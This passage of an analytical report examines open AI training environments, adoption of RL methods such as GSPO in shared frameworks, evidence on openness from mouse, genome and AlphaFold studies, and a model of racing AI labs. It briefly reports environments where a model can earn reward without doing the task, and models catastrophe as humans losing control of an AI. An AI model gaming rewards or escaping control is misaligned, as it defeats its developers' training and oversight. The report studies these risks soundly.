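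The total overstates what people can train on. Prime Intellect checked several of the programming collections by running the tests on the unfixed program, where they should fail, and again after applying the known correct fix, when they should pass. This left 4,522 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and 2,232 of the 4,703 in ByteDance's Multi-SWE. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-rebench V2* because a shortage of large, reproducible task sets was holding back RL for programming. Only 6,275 of its 32,079 tasks remained after the checks, partly because the software for running them didn't work for entire programming languages. The checks can't catch a test that rejects another correct fix because, say, the fix words an error message differently.

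*Avalon-M1* (2026), a November report on a model trained in 147 environments, describes similar problems with nearly all the open environments its developers used, including incomplete instructions and ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The developers built most of the 147 themselves and say they plan to release them, along with repaired versions of popular open environments.

Some companies that train large models do publish their environments. On 4 June 2026 NVIDIA released the environments and datasets it had used for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, in a package that added more than 70 environments, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Some of the mathematics questions in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide come from the dataset that ByteDance and Tsinghua had published with DAPO. NVIDIA sells the chips other people would use for such training, so it has less to lose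 by publishing than a lab that sells access to a model. In October the Chinese company Xiaomi released environments, a training framework and a small starting model with *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). These releases are exceptions, and *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) says that even the most prominent "open-source" models keep their core training data and recipes unpublished.

Hugging Face and Meta are trying to repeat Gym's success. According to *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, they started OpenEnv in October 2025 and moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. OpenEnv keeps Gym's "reset" and "step" commands and adds a third for checking the environment's state. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists NVIDIA, Microsoft and Prime Intellect on the project's technical committee, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and still labels the project experimental.

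A common interface makes environments easier to connect but doesn't make their rewards correct. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint by writing code. When the scoring system timed out, it returned zero, the same score a bad painting would receive. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of training.

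### How many methods the frameworks include

A training framework for reinforcement learning has the model write answers, collects the rewards, computes the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and updates the weights, often across hundreds of chips. Users can switch on any method the framework includes by changing a setting or two, but they have to code other methods themselves.

In an October 2026 study, Pan measured how often published methods reach seven open frameworks: OpenRLHF, slime, AReaL, ByteDance's verl, Hugging Face's TRL, Alibaba's ROLL and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. Pan started with 6,939 papers on language models and reinforcement learning that appeared between January 2025 and June 2026, classified them by title and abstract, and found 1,598 that proposed a general training method rather than one for a particular application. Pan then searched each framework's code history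 for when each method first appeared, and searched the code for citations to find methods under unfamiliar names.

Only 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3%) reached any framework. Seven of them are in three or more frameworks, and only one is on by default for every user.

The low rate doesn't depend much on how Pan counted. Some papers mention a new method only in the body, so a classification based on abstracts would miss it. Pan read 70 reports on new models in full to estimate the effect, and found that counting such methods would lower the rate to 2.1% at most. Four other frameworks met Pan's criteria, and adding them would raise the rate to 2.4%.

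Pan also grouped the papers by quarter and counted how many methods a framework included within 180 days. That count stayed between five and seven for five quarters while the number of papers rose from 72 to 386, so the share included fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

Frameworks added three new methods in the first quarter of 2025 and ten in the fourth, but at least part of that rise comes from the study's design. The study covers only papers published from January 2025 onward, so methods added in the first quarter could come from at most three months of papers, while those added in the fourth could come from a whole year.

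When a framework includes a method, it is usually added soon after publication. For the 49 recent methods with exact dates, the median time from first publication to inclusion was 30 days. In five cases, the framework had the method before the preprint appeared. The median leaves out methods that were never included, so it is not an estimate of how long a typical author should expect to wait.

### GSPO's first week

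Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, was one of the fastest methods to reach shared software. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba proposed it in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* to fix a problem with GRPO in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In one such model, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each training update. This could make the probabilities of individual tokens jump, and training sometimes collapsed so badly that going back to an earlier copy of the model didn't help.

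GRPO compares the new and old probability of each token separately. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose that one token in a 2,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the others don't change. In GRPO that token's ratio is 2. If the answer was good, this is over the limit of 1.27 that Alibaba used, so the token is ignored. If the answer was bad, the limit doesn't apply in that direction, and the token counts double. In GSPO the ratio is 2^(1/2000), or about 1.00035, for every token in the answer. That is within GSPO's much narrower limit of 1.0004, so one erratic token has almost no effect.

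Alibaba had previously stabilized GRPO by recording which experts each answer used and forcing the updated model to use the same ones. This took extra memory and communication. Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with this version of GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO scored higher on mathematics and programming tests with the same amount of computing, and Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models.

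The GSPO preprint appeared on 24 July 2025. TRL added the method on 27 July, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime added it within a week of publication. NeMo-RL added it later, removed it the next day, and restored it with better tests four days after that. By October 2026 all seven frameworks had it. Of the 43 other papers that proposed general methods in July 2025, only two had their methods added to any of the seven.

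Three days is hardly enough time to repeat experiments on a model of that size, so TRL's quick decision isn't independent evidence that GSPO works as well as Alibaba reported. People can also use a method successfully for months before anyone knows which part of it matters, and Alibaba's explanation of why GSPO works may be partly wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment that removed the weighting by s and kept only the limit on it. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped. That suggests GSPO helps mainly because it ignores answers whose probability has changed too much, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

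Inclusion doesn't show how many people use a method either. Pan read the reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, and only one model's developers said they had used GSPO. A few of those models came out before GSPO, and Qwen3 wasn't among the 13. Only four reports named one of the seven frameworks, since most large developers train with their own software.

Later methods have built on GSPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies it to control how answer length changes during training. TRL included the new method four days after the preprint appeared, but none of the other six frameworks had done so by October.

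### What the included methods had in common

Pan compared two groups of general methods from 2025, the 31 that reached a framework and 150 that didn't. The percentages below exclude papers that didn't report the feature in question.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Names a training failure it tries to fix | 84% | 70% |
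| Links to its training code | 44% | 44% |
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Adjusts part of an existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Adds a new training stage or model | 26% | 53% |

Among the methods that reached a framework, those tested on large models and those that required only small changes stand out. If these shares hold for all 769 general methods from 2025, roughly 15% of those tested on a model with 30 billion parameters or more reached a framework, compared with about 3% of the rest.

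Several companies maintain frameworks and could have produced this pattern by favoring their own work. Pan removed every paper from those companies, and both gaps remained, at 32% against 8% for large models and 29% against 10% for adjustments to an existing loss. But a team that can train a large model usually has other advantages, such as a well-known name and a product that uses the method. GSPO had all of these. So the comparison can't show that a bigger experiment would have gotten a particular method included.

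The equal shares for methods with and without released code are more surprising, because code made a big difference to outsiders trying to reproduce older RL methods. Outsiders may not have needed released code for the newer methods because the changes were small. A programmer who knows GRPO can write GSPO from its formula, and accepted proposals changed a median of 117 lines in the framework's own code. Among methods that reached three or more frameworks, named people who were not authors made 40 of the 70 additions, and the authors made six.

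The equality is also uncertain. With so few included papers, the true share that release code could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Pan checked only the first version of each preprint, so code that came later didn't count, and code release was one of the two features on which Pan's two readers disagreed most. Every method in the study had a public paper, so the study provides no evidence about methods that labs never describe.

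### Unanswered proposals

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a framework, rarely rejected methods in public. They declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. Pan searched 26,960 public discussions and code proposals and found no trace of 1,500 of the 1,561.

People who did propose a method often got no answer from maintainers. Pan found 28 proposals that included code for methods the frameworks still lacked. Seventeen were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had previously approved a change to that framework. Accepted proposals had been open for a median of 6.5 days.

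Limited attention therefore explains some of the missing methods, but can't directly explain the ones nobody proposed. Authors may not bother to propose their methods, since they already get credit for the paper. Other researchers may have read the papers and decided that the methods weren't worth adding. If so, the five to seven methods added each quarter could be close to the number of useful new ones, and the growing number of papers would matter less. Earlier RL research gives some reason to suspect this, because several widely cited improvements disappeared under more careful testing.

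Many papers also address problems that users don't report. Of the general methods, 218 address rewards that come too rarely, but Pan found no user who named this problem in the frameworks' public discussions. The most common specific complaint, in 12 discussions, was that the software generating answers and the software training the model computed different probabilities for the same text, and only 20 methods address it. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because people use these discussions mainly to report software faults, and rare rewards aren't one.

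Testing can delay a method even when a maintainer notices it immediately. In June 2025 a NeMo-RL developer wrote code for a newly published correction to a training penalty, saw no gain in experiments, and withdrew the code. A year later NeMo-RL made the correction standard for every run that uses the penalty.

Publishing a method can make it available to thousands of researchers within days, but releasing more code probably wouldn't greatly increase the number of methods that reach shared software. Independent tests on large models might do more, because they would help maintainers choose among hundreds of papers. CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, may be an example, since TRL added it in a change named after a large study that had compared RL methods.

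## Evidence on openness and follow-on research

A method can reach a shared framework within days and still lead to very little new research. To measure what openness adds, we would need to know how much other people built on a result after its owner shared it and how much they would have built on it if the owner had withheld it, but we can observe only one of these. Researchers can instead compare open results with closed ones, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

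### Code and citations

Machine learning papers with public code get more citations than papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code at five conferences from 2021 to 2025 had more than twice as many citations on average.

A gap of that size can appear even if releasing code has no effect on citations. In a hypothetical field, 100 strong papers get 100 citations each, and 100 weak papers get 20 each. Authors release code for 80 of the strong papers and 30 of the weak ones.

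| | Strong papers | Weak papers | Average citations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With code | 80 | 30 | 78 |
| Without code | 20 | 70 | 38 |

Papers with code get twice as many citations here only because more of them are strong. This could easily happen in practice, since a good team may have more engineers to tidy its code and more reason to expect people will want it. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that their result is only a correlation.

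Zhou and colleagues go further in their study of NeurIPS and two robotics and control conferences, describing a "positive impact" of code on citations. They compared papers from the same year, so the difference in citations isn't due to older papers having more time to collect them. In every year, the median NeurIPS paper with code had at least as many citations as the median one without it, and the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. But papers from the same year still differ in quality, and authors may post their code after a paper becomes popular and readers ask for it.

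Raff had more information about quality, because he had tried to reproduce the machine learning papers in his sample himself. Papers that he could reproduce got more citations, and so did papers with code. Reproducibility is only a partial measure of quality, though, since a sound experiment can test an unimportant idea. He found no link between reproducibility and citations in economics, psychology or the social sciences. When he pooled those fields using an earlier study's method, the result depended on whether the citation counts came from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar.

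An average across releases may be misleading because most releases probably lead to little further work, while a few support much of the field. Hicsonmez and colleagues checked which earlier projects developers acknowledged in new code, and found that the top 20% of projects received 81.5% of the acknowledgments. Some of the most acknowledged were large models whose developers had shared the weights but not always the training code or data.

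### Cheaper access to engineered mice

A better test needs a case where access changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Economists found such a case in mouse genetics. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice. Cre-lox can switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco makes mice prone to cancer. Scientists had published papers describing hundreds of these mice, but researchers who wanted to use one needed an expensive license and had to report to DuPont every year. DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries.

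In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont that lifted these conditions. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Only access changed, not the papers or the mice, much as if a lab released the code for a paper it had published years earlier.

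In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) took 2,223 papers that introduced 2,638 new mice between 1992 and 1998, and collected the citations to those papers through 2006. Of the mice, 212 were made with DuPont's techniques. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, made with a technique whose patent the University of Utah held but didn't enforce. Nearly everyone who cited one of these papers had used the mouse, so citations are a better measure of follow-on research here than in machine learning.

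The economists used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose papers on knock-out mice fall from 20 citations a year to 15 as they age, while papers on Onco mice fall from 20 to 19. If Onco papers would otherwise have declined at the same rate, the agreement raised their citations by 19/15 − 1, or 27%. Permanent differences in quality between the two groups don't affect the result, because the method compares only changes.

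Citations to the DuPont mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others, according to a later paper by the economist Heidi Williams that summarizes the 2008 results. Most of the increase came from researchers and institutions that hadn't cited that mouse before. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that were new to papers on that mouse. A laboratory with an unusual idea might not pay for an expensive license just to try it, so it makes sense that cheap access would attract newcomers.

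The sources of the extra citations also fit the explanation. Before the agreements, researchers had trouble getting Cre-lox mice at all, and afterward the extra citations came from journals of basic research. Onco mice had been easier to get, but scientists needed separate licenses as they moved toward applications, and citations from applied journals rose after the Onco agreement. A general boom in mouse research wouldn't easily explain this difference.

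The 20 to 40% is still a relative figure. If some scientists switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, citations would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the method would overstate the growth in total mouse research. The agreements also provided for the Jackson Laboratory, a large nonprofit supplier, to distribute the mice, so some of the effect may come from easier delivery rather than easier licensing.

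### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The race to sequence the human genome is a closer example of a company publishing in a prestigious journal while restricting its data. In February 2001, the public Human Genome Project published a draft of the genome in *Nature*, and the company Celera published its own in *Science*. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours of sequencing. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But users couldn't pass it on, and companies needed a license for any product based on it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though it was public knowledge that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and make them free.

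*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

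Celera's restrictions alone can't explain the full size of these raw gaps. Part of the public project had focused on genes with known medical importance, so the genes left for Celera were probably less promising. Scientists had also published less about them before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gaps shrank to about 20 to 30%.

She then followed the same genes over time. When a gene entered the public domain, the number of papers published about it each year rose by 0.11, or 45% of the average for all genes. The increase began in the first year and lasted until the end of her data, so it didn't come only from finished papers that scientists had held back until the restrictions ended.

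Her last test compared Celera genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict which year it was sequenced. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon converged. But scientists had linked a smaller share of the later group to a trait or disease, and that group never caught up, though the difference was statistically significant only in some years. The pattern is consistent with one extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by about one year.

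The restrictions had an effect even though academics could use the data and companies could buy a license. Celera had a reason to agree on a price, since it would have earned nothing from a diagnostic test that nobody developed. Williams suggests that negotiations failed because Celera couldn't know what a test would cost to develop, and because companies often negotiated after spending money on research, when they had little bargaining power. Researchers may also have worried about the gene patents Celera was seeking, most of which it never received, so her estimates probably reflect the threat of patents as well as the data restrictions. As with the mice, some scientists may have studied other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller.

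### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is closer to this report's subject because a private AI lab released both the system and its results. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and put 365,000 predicted protein structures in a free database. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

#### Research on less familiar proteins

Before AlphaFold 2's release, only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a leading curated database had a structure determined by experiment, so its predictions were mainly useful for the rest. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used this difference to measure AlphaFold 2's effect on research other than structure determination. After the release, the number of papers on proteins that had lacked an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins that had one, depending on how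 the study counted papers covering several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%.

Before the release, scientists had written at least nine times as many papers about the average solved protein as about the average unsolved one, but Hill and Stein assume that research on both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without the release. That is plausible because the two had followed similar trends since 2017. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the tool caused at least part of the shift.

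These results are better evidence about the direction of research than about its total amount. Suppose that biologists had written 50 papers on each group and then moved five from solved to unsolved proteins. The split would become 55 to 45, so papers on unsolved proteins would rise 22% relative to papers on solved ones, while the total stayed at 100.

Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug research on the unsolved proteins. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work private. Drug research could also come later, because biologists may need to learn what a protein does before chemists have a reason to target it.

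#### Experiments continued

After AlphaFold 2, biologists kept depositing new protein structures in the public archive at about the same rate, and leading journals kept publishing them, even though the predictions could have replaced many experiments, which can take years and cost $100,000 or more per structure. Many biologists used the predictions to help with their experiments. In X-ray studies, a similar known structure can serve as a starting point for interpreting the data. For proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, the share of studies using this method rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

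Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold 2 could predict with high confidence. They estimate that when it could predict the whole structure this way, AlphaFold 2 raised the number of experimental structures for a protein by 41%. If the protein had already been solved, it raised the number of further structures by 64%. The total number of experimental structures could still have stayed flat, as Hill and Stein found, if experiments on well-predicted proteins replaced experiments on poorly predicted ones.

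Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for unsolved proteins, and those that did appear were more often of proteins similar to known ones. By contrast, a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy, found that scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 were more likely to publish new structures, including structures unlike any known. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, describes the second finding as a sign that AlphaFold 2 reduces the risk of exploring unfamiliar proteins.

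The Innovation Growth Lab's result may partly reflect who chose to use AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein cite a study in which highly productive structural biologists, who might have solved more unusual structures anyway, were more likely to adopt it. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by comparing proteins instead of scientists. AlphaFold 2 tends to predict well-studied protein families best, which could bias their comparison, but they adjust for several such differences. Their evidence on which structures biologists solved is therefore stronger. Biologists could still have written more papers about unfamiliar proteins, as Hill and Stein found, without solving those proteins' structures in the laboratory.

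The Innovation Growth Lab also found that growth in direct and indirect citations to AlphaFold 2 was still accelerating almost five years after its release, while growth for other major biology papers had tapered off. AlphaFold 2's effect on patents and clinical research was more mixed, and other advances in structural biology often had about as much effect.

#### The tool or its openness?

None of these studies can separate the effect of openness from the effect of having AlphaFold 2 at all. That would require comparing the actual release with a hypothetical one in which DeepMind built the same system but restricted access, as it initially did with AlphaFold 3. Richardson credits the tool's success to its being free, accessible and accurate, but its accuracy might have mattered much more than its being free.

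The studies also can't show how much releasing the code mattered. Hill and Stein's comparison depends on the database because it tracks what happened to proteins that gained a free prediction. If DeepMind had posted the predictions and kept the code private, many biologists would still have had what they needed. Groups that wanted to improve the system or predict the structures of newly designed proteins would have lost more.

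### What happened after Meta opened LLaMA

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examines, among other things, which language models developers open, using 86 models with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test marked out of 100. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model with a 10-point lead over the best existing open model. Companies were less likely than other organizations to open their models, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies.

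These numbers don't prove that a lead makes a company choose secrecy, because a company that already plans to sell access may spend more on training and end up with a better model. Either way, if the best language models are more likely to be closed, comparing open and closed models could hide some of the benefit of openness. The citation studies have the opposite bias, because comparing papers with and without code will exaggerate that benefit if the best papers are more likely to have code.

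Habibi also looks at what happened after Meta made its LLaMA model available to researchers on 24 February 2023. The study tracks weekly activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share and edit code, for about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models and 4,800 who had contributed to popular software unrelated to AI. The language model researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the other group's, depending on the method and the period.

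The comparison group is the biggest weakness. Habibi compared language model researchers with programmers outside AI, because LLaMA might have affected other AI researchers too. But those programmers weren't caught up in the excitement about language models in early 2023, so the comparison can't rule out that research would have surged that spring even if Meta had released nothing. Activity among the language model researchers was already rising before the release. Adjusting for a steady trend made little difference, but the growth may not have been steady.

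The way Habibi chose the researchers could also create a false effect. The list of papers comes from a database downloaded in January 2024. If it includes papers finished after LLaMA's release, some researchers are in the study because they were writing code that spring.

Habibi checked whether OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March could explain the increase instead. The increase was smaller but still significant in the weeks before that date, and daily activity didn't jump when GPT-4 came out. This gives some support to the idea that openness mattered, since GPT-4 was closed and researchers couldn't modify it. But Habibi has no data on who used LLaMA, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to claim that LLaMA's release caused the increase.

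The headline range probably also exaggerates the change. It averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one contribution a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. In plain counts, the increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week. Another estimate from the same counts is 1.133, which appears to be a ratio. If so, the increase was only 13%. Changes to public projects, which are closer to open research, rose 37%, but the increase was statistically clear only among academics.

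LLaMA's release probably led to more research, since people built many later models on it. Habibi's study is consistent with that, but we can't use it to estimate how much more. Like the AlphaFold studies, it combines the effects of openness and a better tool.

### Does exclusivity pay for the research?

These studies mostly measure what happens after a mouse, a gene sequence or a model exists. Supporters of exclusivity worry that if a company expects rivals to copy its work, it may not fund the work in the first place, leaving nothing to share.

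Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, a later draft of the mouse study, include a simple model of this problem. A project has two stages, each of which costs w and succeeds with probability p. If both succeed, the result is worth V. Someone must also take up the first researcher's discovery, which happens with probability A. Later researchers capture an amount ψ of the value at the first one's expense. The first stage is then worth

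pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

Openness raises A, because more people can find and use the discovery, but it also raises ψ. In an invented example, p is 0.5, V is 100 and w is 5. With secrecy, A is 0.5 and ψ is 0, so the first stage is worth 6.25. If openness raises A to 0.9 and ψ to 10, the first stage is worth 10.75, so the first researcher gains from being open. If ψ rises to 30 instead, the first stage is worth only 1.75, and nobody would pay for it if it cost 7 instead of 5.

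A higher A is valuable to a university scientist, who often depends on other people to develop a discovery. A large AI lab may gain much less from outside help because it can develop its own discoveries, and its first stage can also be very expensive. Both differences make the argument for exclusivity stronger for AI labs than for the academics in the mouse study.

#### Celera's entry into the race

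Celera is an example of how exclusivity might help research. When it announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome within three years, the public project was aiming to finish by 2005. The public project then moved its target to 2003 and promised an early draft, and many observers credited Celera with the change. If Celera started sequencing because it expected to sell its data, its restrictions on that data could have slowed research on the genes they covered while speeding up research on all the others.

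Even a small speedup from Celera's entry could have made up for the loss. Williams's simplest comparison, which probably overstates the damage, implies that the restrictions led to about 1,400 fewer papers by 2009. Scientists published about two papers per gene over those nine years, or roughly 6,200 a year for all 27,882 genes. If Celera's entry brought all that research forward by three months, the gain would be about 1,550 papers. The estimate is very rough because some of the research didn't depend on the full sequence, but it shows why the 20 to 30% loss isn't enough to determine whether Celera was good for science.

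Williams says her study takes Celera's entry as given and doesn't test whether the hope of exclusivity attracted the company. She also points out that exclusivity isn't the only way to pay for research. A government could have bought Celera's rights and put the genes in the public domain, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone else.

#### Which studies test the argument?

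Only the mouse study tests any part of it. If weaker protection discouraged people from creating new research tools, scientists would have made fewer Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no such fall. But DuPont's techniques already existed by then, so the study can't show whether a company would pay to develop the next technique if it expected to lose control of it. The 2009 draft explicitly leaves aside how to pay for the original discovery.

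Habibi's finding that developers tend to keep leading models closed is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that they would have trained weaker models if they had expected to share them. The theoretical model in the last part of Habibi's paper assumes a trade-off between immediate income and faster improvement, and doesn't test it. AlphaFold 2 shows that a company will sometimes fund expensive research and give away the result, but we can't infer from one such decision how often companies would do this if sharing were normal.

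### From mice and genes to AI

The mouse and gene studies are the best evidence that restricting access reduces follow-on research, and the same mechanism probably operates in AI. A university group with an unusual idea about how a model works can't test it by sending questions through an API, just as a laboratory with an unusual idea about a gene wouldn't buy a costly license to test it. If the mouse results apply to AI, openness should bring more newcomers and a wider range of projects, as well as more papers.

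The percentages can't be applied directly to AI, because AI research differs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Outsiders can often rebuild a withheld AI method. They produced working versions of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 3 about four to seven months after the papers appeared, while Celera's restrictions lasted up to two years. This should make secrecy less harmful in AI. But private training data and environments can be much harder to replace, as Google's chip designs were, and withholding them may do as much damage as Celera's restrictions did.

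A mouse laboratory could start work after paying a small fee, but running the largest AI models requires a lot of expensive hardware, so releasing them may help well-funded groups the most. Celera's customers also knew that the public project would soon make the same data free. Researchers waiting for an open model as good as a closed one have no such guarantee, because they depend on another developer choosing to release it.

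## Whether openness speeds or slows the leading labs

The mouse and gene studies measured what many scientists did once they could use someone else's discovery, but the few leading AI labs compete with one another to make the discoveries. If they all published their findings, each could skip work that another had already done, which would speed them up. OpenAI saved such work when it built its first GPT model on Google's transformer. But having to publish would also slow the labs down, because a lab that can't keep its findings secret can't keep a lead for long, and so has less reason to spend billions of dollars trying to get one.

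The case for the second effect rests mostly on economic models. The one that deals most directly with publishing is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. It estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get through a critical period of AI development, and that a rule binding all three would extend that to 69 months. In the model, the labs would choose the slower pace without a rule if every lab published every finding immediately.

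### How the race works in Gan's model

Gan's "takeoff period" starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab puts a fixed share of it into capability research, which makes its models more powerful, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

The research share determines when a lab reaches the end of the period:

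e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T is the arrival date in months for a lab with research share x. Gan assumes that a lab with a share x₀ of 50% arrives after T₀ = 18 months. The exponent ε is ½, so a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace. At the growth rate γ, research capacity doubles every year, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12).

Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%. Then x₀/x is 2, and its square root is about 1.41. Since 2^(18/12) is about 2.83, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. The left-hand side reaches that value when T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because extra computing power has diminishing returns and a slower lab has more computing power for its later research.

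The labs also share the risk of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI, which would destroy every lab's business, whichever lab caused it. This risk rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later capability level by about 64%. Delay therefore makes later models safer, but it also prolongs the labs' exposure to the models they already have.

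The labs hurry because they are competing for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Three labs that arrive together have equal chances of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under a common rule, the month is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab requires a cut of

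3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percentage points

The 3 appears because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the second term, which represents the contest, 7.5 reflects how much a month's head start matters, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| | Required cut in hazard per month of delay | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
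|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three labs race | 8.25 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, no contest | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

On the slower path, at 0.06%, the labs would almost stop doing capability research and rely on growth in their computing power to reach the end.

### Why full publication slows the labs

Gan then supposes that every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. The labs now advance together, so none can improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster, and they no longer compete.

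Publication also changes how each lab weighs the danger. When three labs work separately, each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they share everything, extra research at one lab moves the common arrival date by only a third as much, and adds a third as much danger, as the same increase at all three. Because both effects shrink in the same proportion, the lab gives danger and delay the same relative weight as a common rule would.

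Both changes matter. If the contest disappeared but the labs still worked separately, they would take 55 months instead of 69, and the chance of catastrophe would be twice as high.

In the model, only full publication and a binding rule on research shares bring the labs to the slower pace. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at the White House in September 2026. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

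### What happens to duplicated work

Gan's result leaves out the first effect, the saving from not repeating one another's research, because sharing findings never makes research more productive in the model. The labs' published input is defined as the average of their research shares, so three labs that each spend 50% on research and share everything take 18 months, as long as one lab working alone.

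Suppose the labs divided the work so well that three labs' research counted three times as much as one's. By the arrival formula, if each kept its share at 50%, they would arrive after about 12.5 months instead of 18. To take 18 months again, each would have to cut its share to about 17%. In this extreme case, publication would slow the labs only if losing the reward for being ahead made them cut their research by more than two-thirds. The true threshold is probably lower, since labs can't divide research perfectly and already learn from one another when they hire each other's staff.

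In Gan's model, the labs would cut their research by far more than that. The proof determines only the labs' combined effective research. If pooling tripled the productivity of their research, each lab would do a third as much, and the takeoff period would still last 69 months. The computing power saved would go to customers instead of bringing the arrival date forward.

Real labs may respond much less. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept improving their models while releasing the weights for free. They don't publish everything, so this isn't a direct test, but it shows that a company can want to advance even when rivals can use the result. Labs also compete through chips, data and customers. Gan assumes that every lab has the same computing power, but a real lab with twice as much as its rivals could still get ahead using findings that everyone had.

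### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three labs, from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its *AI 2027* scenario. The proposal introduces these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed the 50% research share and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how much labs would slow down if these assumptions were right, but it doesn't show how fast they really race.

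The slowdown stays large under several other assumptions. If the period takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common research share is 0.72%, which corresponds to about 48 months under the arrival formula.

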